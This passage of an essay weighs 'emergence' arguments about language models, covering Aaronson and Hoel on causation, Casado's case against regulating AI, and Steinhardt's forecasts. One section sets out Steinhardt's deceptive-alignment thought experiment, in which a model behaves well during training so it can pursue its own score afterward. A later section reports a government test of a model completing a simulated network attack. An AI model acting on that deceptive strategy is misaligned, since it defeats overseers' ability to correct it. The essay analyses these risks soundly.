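Dividing Type 1 into 1a and 1b also replaces surprise with an objective measure, the length of the shortest formula connecting the two levels. Carroll and Parola admit that the difference between the two subtypes is a matter of degree.

They do not try to explain when such higher-level patterns exist, so their scheme doesn't provide the mechanism Yudkowsky wants. But it implies that someone who says planning is emergent in a language model should be able to say which features of the network's activity count as a plan, and what rule determines how one stage of the plan leads to the next. The plan would probably be Type 2, spread over many neurons. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require much the same thing when they ask for a coarse-grained description.

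### Whether higher-level causes add anything

Even if a higher level follows its own rule, one can doubt that it causes anything itself. Erik Hoel has argued that a simplified description can contain more causal information than a complete one. Aaronson's 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, examines an example from Hoel's work.

A system has eight states. If it starts in any of states 1 to 7, it goes to state 1, and if it starts in state 8, it stays there. Hoel's measure asks how much the starting state tells you about the final one when every start is equally likely. The final state is 1 seven times out of eight, so the answer is

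(7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

We can call states 1 to 7 "A" and state 8 "B". Each then always leads to itself. If A and B are equally likely, the starting state provides a full bit of information about the next state. The simplified description seems to have more causal information than the detailed one.

Aaronson replies that the two calculations use different odds. If all eight states are equally likely, then A is seven times as likely as B, and the simplified description also gives only 0.54 bits. Hoel writes that an experimenter, or nature, might set A and B equally often. But the experimenter would have to put the system into some detailed state each time, for instance state 1 half the time and state 8 the other half, and the detailed description would then also give a full bit. Hoel sent Aaronson a five-page response, and Aaronson kept to his view.

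Aaronson accepts that higher-level causes exist. He gives the example of scratching his nose because it itched, and says it would be perverse to explain this with the Standard Model of particle physics. He says reductionists accept such higher-level explanations and reject only the suggestion that they are shocking or create any difficulty for physics.

The same goes for a language model. "It answered 'Paris' because it had learned the capital of France" and "it answered 'Paris' because the arithmetic gave that token the highest probability" can both be true. A defender of AI claims too much by saying that emergence gives the model powers beyond its arithmetic. A critic who says that the arithmetic leaves no room for knowledge also claims too much, as if Aaronson's nose couldn't have itched because it consists of particles.

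### Blocking and asserting

The objection's effect on the emergence reply depends on whether the speaker uses "emergence" to block an inference or to assert that something will happen. Yudkowsky's test can be applied to both uses.

> "Predicting tokens is all it does, but planning could be an emergent ability, so you haven't shown that it can't plan."

Without the word "emergent", the sentence still makes its point that the critic's premise does not support the conclusion. A doctor can say that a rash doesn't prove measles, since allergies also cause rashes, without explaining this patient's rash. Similarly, the defender needs only one example of a system that does complicated things by simple steps, and Rule 110 is enough. The sentence makes no prediction about the model, so it is no objection that it doesn't explain the model's behavior.

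> "Make the model a hundred times larger and general intelligence will emerge."

The sentence makes the same prediction if "emerge" is replaced with "arise". This time that is a serious problem, because the speaker needs a reason to expect intelligence and "emerge" seemed to supply it. The sentence gives no reason why a hundred times should be enough, or why intelligence should arise rather than just better spelling.

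cardboarddreams, in *“Emergence” isn’t an explanation, it’s a prayer*, finds the same switch in arguments about the brain. We know that consciousness arises from neurons, because we have observed it. It does not follow that intelligence will arise from artificial neurons in large numbers, though the essay says that people rely on the first fact to justify projects based on the second. It goes too far when it adds that people can recognise emergence only in retrospect. Physicists predict phase transitions, and epidemiologists can estimate the threshold for herd immunity before an outbreak.

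A comment on *The Reality of Emergence* shows the size of the gap by considering every possible system of 10¹¹ neurons, roughly the number in a human brain. The modest claim is that at least one of these systems is conscious, which any reader can confirm. The ambitious claim is that most of them are, so that enough randomly connected neurons would be bound to become conscious. Evidence for the modest claim gives almost no support to the ambitious one.

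AI developers don't connect neurons at random, so a defender can fill the gap by claiming that training tends to find the rare arrangements that work. This is an empirical claim, which evidence such as Epoch AI's record of steady gains on many tests can support. A good forecast also makes clear what evidence would count against it. Snell and colleagues named an ability and a model size in their forecast about hard programming problems, so a larger model could prove it wrong. They could have made the same prediction without the word "emergent".

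The word "just" fails the same test. "The model got the sum right, but it's just statistics" predicts nothing more than "the model got the sum right using statistics", and neither predicts which sums the model will get wrong. A critic who thinks statistical methods must fail on some kind of problem has to name the kind, as Doctorow did when he said they cannot cope with surprises.

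## What the emergence reply shows about danger

Doctorow claims that language models cannot cope with surprises, and a similar claim appears in arguments about regulation. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also points to something that statistical methods cannot do, and he sees no reason yet to regulate AI differently from other software. In 2024 he campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large models to test them and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Fortune (2024) described him as particularly forceful among the investors who opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

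### Casado's argument from simulation

Casado explained his view in June 2024 in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*. Before he became an investor, he simulated physical systems while working in the nuclear weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He describes AI as "distribution in, distribution out", meaning that a language model learns the patterns in its training text and answers by a kind of averaging, so it becomes less accurate where examples are rare. In his view, people did the hard work when they sorted the world into concepts such as "tree" and "rock", and the model only recovers those concepts from what they wrote.

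Casado adds that the world is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most distinct situations are rare. A help-desk chatbot might answer 90 per cent of requests because most of them are password resets, while people still handle half of the kinds of problem that come in. Many physical systems are also nonlinear, so small errors grow quickly and no available computer can predict the systems for long. He argues that a machine acting in the physical world would have to simulate it. He therefore expects no "step change", only more of the steady progress that AI has made for 80 years.

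Liron Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, summarises Casado's position as the view that AI is a buzzword for statistical models and simulations, and so poses no existential threat. That is a little unfair, because Casado told his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, that matching a model to well-understood mathematics "doesn't mean that they're dangerous or not dangerous". His colleague Anjney Midha came closer to the view Shapira describes. Asked about catastrophic harms in a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, he dismissed "entirely non-existent concerns" and called AI models "no different than databases or other tools".

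### The premise that the inference needs

Written out, the inference from mechanism to safety is:

1. The system works by statistics.
2. Nothing that works by statistics can do what a catastrophe would require.
3. So the system cannot cause a catastrophe.

Midha's remark leaves out the second line, and the emergence reply answers it well. Even databases differ in how dangerous they are. A list of stolen passwords helps a thief in a way that a library catalogue doesn't, though both store and retrieve records.

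Casado does supply a second line, so his opponents have to argue about whether it is true. Labenz replied that people don't simulate the universe either; they look at their surroundings and choose the next action, and a machine might choose better. Casado answered that physical action requires an understanding of physics, and that in language there was "0 indication" that models would be good at new things. GPT-6 Astra's proofs of open Erdős problems count only partly against his second claim, because he had already allowed that computers can do very well in fields where fixed rules narrow the search, such as chess. Mathematics with a proof checker is one of those fields.

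His premise is weakest where the danger does not depend on physics or new ideas. Someone breaking into a computer network, for example, works with text and code. The heavy tail of odd situations also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt succeeds than to a self-driving car, which must handle almost all of them because one failure can kill.

Casado said he would change his mind if a model could simulate nonlinear systems for longer than ordinary programs can. This would be a fair test of his views on computing but a poor test of danger, because human criminals are dangerous and couldn't pass it either.

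### Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI"

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used emergence to argue for concern. In January 2022 he published a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*, which takes its title from Anderson. The main post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity. It gives five examples:

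- *Uranium*: a little does nothing special, but a lot of it packed closely enough starts a nuclear reaction.
- *DNA*: small molecules such as calcium cannot usefully store information, but a molecule as large as DNA can hold a genome.
- *Water*: a single molecule isn't wet, because wetness comes from the forces among many molecules spread through a fabric.
- *Traffic*: 10,000 cars might get along a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 might take more than an hour.
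- *Specialisation*: in small populations nearly everyone has to find or grow food, while larger and denser ones can support people who do other work.

Steinhardt keeps the term "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium has one, but specialisation increases gradually as a population grows.

He then lists four shifts in the history of AI:

| Shift | What had grown | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from data became practical | Computer storage | 1995 |
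| Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods | Computing power and data | 2015 |
| Models learned tasks from a few examples in the prompt | Model size and training data | 2020 |
| Grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising | Training time | 2021 |

The gaps between these dates shrink from twenty years to five to one, so Steinhardt predicted that trends in AI would break more and more often. Researchers who forecast by extending trends would then miss the most important changes. He conceded that he might have picked convenient cases and remembered recent ones better, but offered to bet on further phase transitions. Four cases are very few, and the first two concern which methods were practical for researchers, not how a network changes as it grows. Steinhardt also relied on examples from other sciences, especially biology, where qualitative changes with size are common, and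 said these had influenced him about as much as the examples from AI.

In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) wrote that most people predict how AI will fail by looking at current systems or at human beings. He wanted them to use thought experiments as well, without letting these dominate. In *More Is Different for AI*, he also argued that well-chosen experiments on today's systems reveal a good deal about later ones. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as he knew, every neural network since had been vulnerable to them. A later post, *Anchor Weights for ML*, gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems 3 and thought experiments 2, out of a total of 10.7 for all the guides it lists.

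### A thought experiment and a pile of uranium

Steinhardt's main thought experiment, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, concerns *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves as its developers want during training and differently afterwards. Suppose developers score each of a model's actions and adjust its parameters to raise that score, but the model perfectly maximises a different score of its own, added up over all future rounds.

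In a made-up example, the developers' preferred action earns 1 point on the model's own score and another action earns 3. Training lasts 10 rounds and use lasts 1,000. If the model takes the 3-point action in the first round, training changes it and it earns 1 point in every later round, for a total of 1,012. If it takes the preferred action throughout training, training doesn't change it, and it can then earn 3 points a round in use, for a total of 3,010. A perfect maximiser would therefore look well behaved throughout training.

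Steinhardt found this story "pretty crazy and implausible" when he first heard it, because it required long-term planning and an understanding of the training process, and AI systems were bad at both. He later gave that reaction less weight because both abilities might emerge without anyone designing them. But he thought the story was unlikely to come true as written. It is unclear why training would produce a model that maximises a score at all. Models also usually learn what their developers reward before they learn to make long plans, and detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He still had a looser worry that models might acquire "drives", similar to hunger and curiosity in people, that lead them to pursue plans over long periods. This made him more interested in examining how a model reaches its answers and in checking whether larger models behave worse in unfamiliar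 situations.

Steinhardt ends with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. He writes that a pile of uranium 56 layers high would have done nothing, while one of 57 layers, left alone, would have killed everyone nearby within two hours. Fermi knew the threshold from theory and careful measurement, and he had cadmium rods that could stop the reaction. AI researchers in 2022 had no comparable measure or control.

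### How the forecast has fared

Steinhardt's general prediction has held up well. Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues listed more than a hundred abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Long-term planning, which Steinhardt counted among AI's weaknesses, has improved greatly. Astra worked for 15 and 16 hours on the two Erdős problems it solved within Epoch AI's official limits. This makes it less far-fetched that a model could plan around its own training, but the ability to plan far ahead is not evidence of a hidden aim.

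His claims about sharpness have held up less well. One of his graphs shows GPT-3's BLEU score for translation rising from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words match a human translation. If a model gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, these four rates are *p*, *p*², *p*³ and *p*⁴. BLEU takes their geometric mean, which is *p*^2.5. On that rough assumption, the fivefold rise in BLEU corresponds to slightly less than a doubling of *p*, from about 30 to 57 per cent.

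Breaks in trends have not clearly become more frequent either. Epoch AI's index of general ability changed pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has since followed nearly a straight line. This criticism only partly applies to Steinhardt, because his definition of emergence never required sudden change. A researcher who extrapolated from 2021 scores would still have failed to predict most of what models can do in 2026.

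### From "may appear" to "will be dangerous"

The emergence of new abilities doesn't by itself show that dangerous ones will emerge. Steinhardt warns in a footnote that emergence doesn't let people "just predict whatever we want". He expected planning and awareness of the environment because they help with many kinds of tasks, so varied training would tend to produce them. This reasoning can extend to some dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, which draws on the programming ability that AI companies work hard to improve. It is much harder to extend to hostility, which helps with few of the tasks that developers train for. One reader of the post objected that the story depends on training being likely to produce deception or malevolence, and that nobody had justified this.

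The emergence reply can't fill the gap because it applies to almost everything. The Irish Times' *With €520bn expected to be invested in AI this year* mentions flocking starlings, the wetness of water, Adam Smith's markets and Leo Tolstoy's view of history before it turns to whether general intelligence will emerge from larger models. None of those cases helps answer that question. The reply also applies to weather and sand piles. Air and water obey the same laws in a drizzle and a hurricane, and a grain of sand added to a pile may do nothing or start an avalanche. Since emergence covers both the mild and the destructive outcomes, it doesn't help predict which a new system will resemble.

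The emergence reply can still correct a mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the next model could do serious harm, then lowers that estimate to 1 per cent on hearing that the model is "just statistics". The reply is a good reason to return to 10 per cent, but not to go higher. Evidence raises the probability of danger only if it is more likely to appear when a system is dangerous than when it is harmless, and "its parts do not settle what it can do" is equally true of dangerous and harmless systems.

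Unpredictability also supports more than one policy. Steinhardt argues that researchers should prepare now because some failures may arrive too quickly for them to wait. Casado (2024) starts from the same uncertainty in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, but concludes that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the new kind of risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. He points out that people called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

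Which policy is better depends on the probability of serious harm, its size, and the cost of acting early, and unpredictability doesn't determine any of these. A precaution that costs a billion dollars and would prevent a trillion-dollar loss is worth taking if that loss has more than a one in 1,000 chance of happening. Casado can reply that delay also leads to deaths, since he believes AI already drives more safely than people and diagnoses better than doctors. The past false alarms he cites are relevant evidence, but mostly about weak systems. GPT-2 could not name the president in 1880, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about models that can write and run their own programs.

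Casado also remembers people worrying that Saddam Hussein would use PlayStations to simulate nuclear weapons. But someone who can simulate a bomb still needs uranium to build one, so the ability alone isn't enough to cause a disaster. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from AI should therefore say what else it would take and who or what would provide it.

### What follows from the "mirage"

Some sudden gains come from the choice of metric. This finding, especially in the strong form that Schaeffer gave it in public, suggests a reason to worry less. If abilities grow smoothly, developers should see a dangerous one coming, and nobody needs to fear a jump like the one from 56 layers to 57.

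The dispute over this finding also came up in Casado's interview with Labenz, before they turned to regulation. Labenz said that a model's practical usefulness can jump even if the underlying curve is smooth, and Casado replied "Totally". Casado later said that emergent behaviour was "expected anyways", so his own case for calm doesn't depend on emergence being a mirage.

Labenz's point is correct, and uranium illustrates it. Each generation of neutrons in a pile is *k* times as large as the last, and adding uranium raises *k* smoothly. After 1,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/23,000 of its starting value if *k* is 0.99, but grows to about 21,000 times that value if *k* is 1.01. Fermi was safe because he measured a smooth quantity and knew which value was dangerous, but smoothness would not have protected someone who did neither.

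The same thing happens when AI attempts a long task. If a network break-in takes 30 steps and each must succeed, a model that manages each step 80 per cent of the time completes the whole sequence about once in 800 attempts. At 90 per cent it succeeds about once in 24, and at 96 per cent about three times in ten. An all-or-nothing score exaggerates how suddenly the model improved, but it is the score that matters to the network's owner, who may lose everything, but only if every step succeeds.

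The mirage finding therefore supports watching models more closely. Someone who counts the steps of an attack that a model completes could see progress well before the first complete attack, but this is useful only if they have decided in advance what to do.

### Testing for the ability itself

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But even one success refutes the claim that a system built on next-token prediction cannot carry out such an attack, whether the model averages, reasons or combines thousands of narrow rules. The result also outdates the vaguer warning that hacking ability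 might one day emerge.

A result like this leaves other questions open. A simulated network may lack the alert defenders and unexpected obstacles of a real one. The test measures what a model can do when someone sets it the task, not what it would do unasked. It also doesn't measure marginal risk in Casado's sense, which would require comparing attackers who have the model with similar attackers who have only ordinary tools. Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the outcome. Astra, for example, solved further Erdős problems when it had a larger budget.

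Casado asks for evidence before governments write new rules, and tests of this kind could provide it. This weakens his case against SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, although he could support testing and still object to making it mandatory or to the bill's other requirements.

Tests cover only models that already exist. People still have to forecast what an untrained model will do, and Steinhardt's warning that trends can break applies to those forecasts. Developers can avoid forecasting as far ahead by testing copies saved during training, much as Fermi took measurements while his pile grew. But they would still lack a theory like Fermi's, which told him how many more layers he could safely add.
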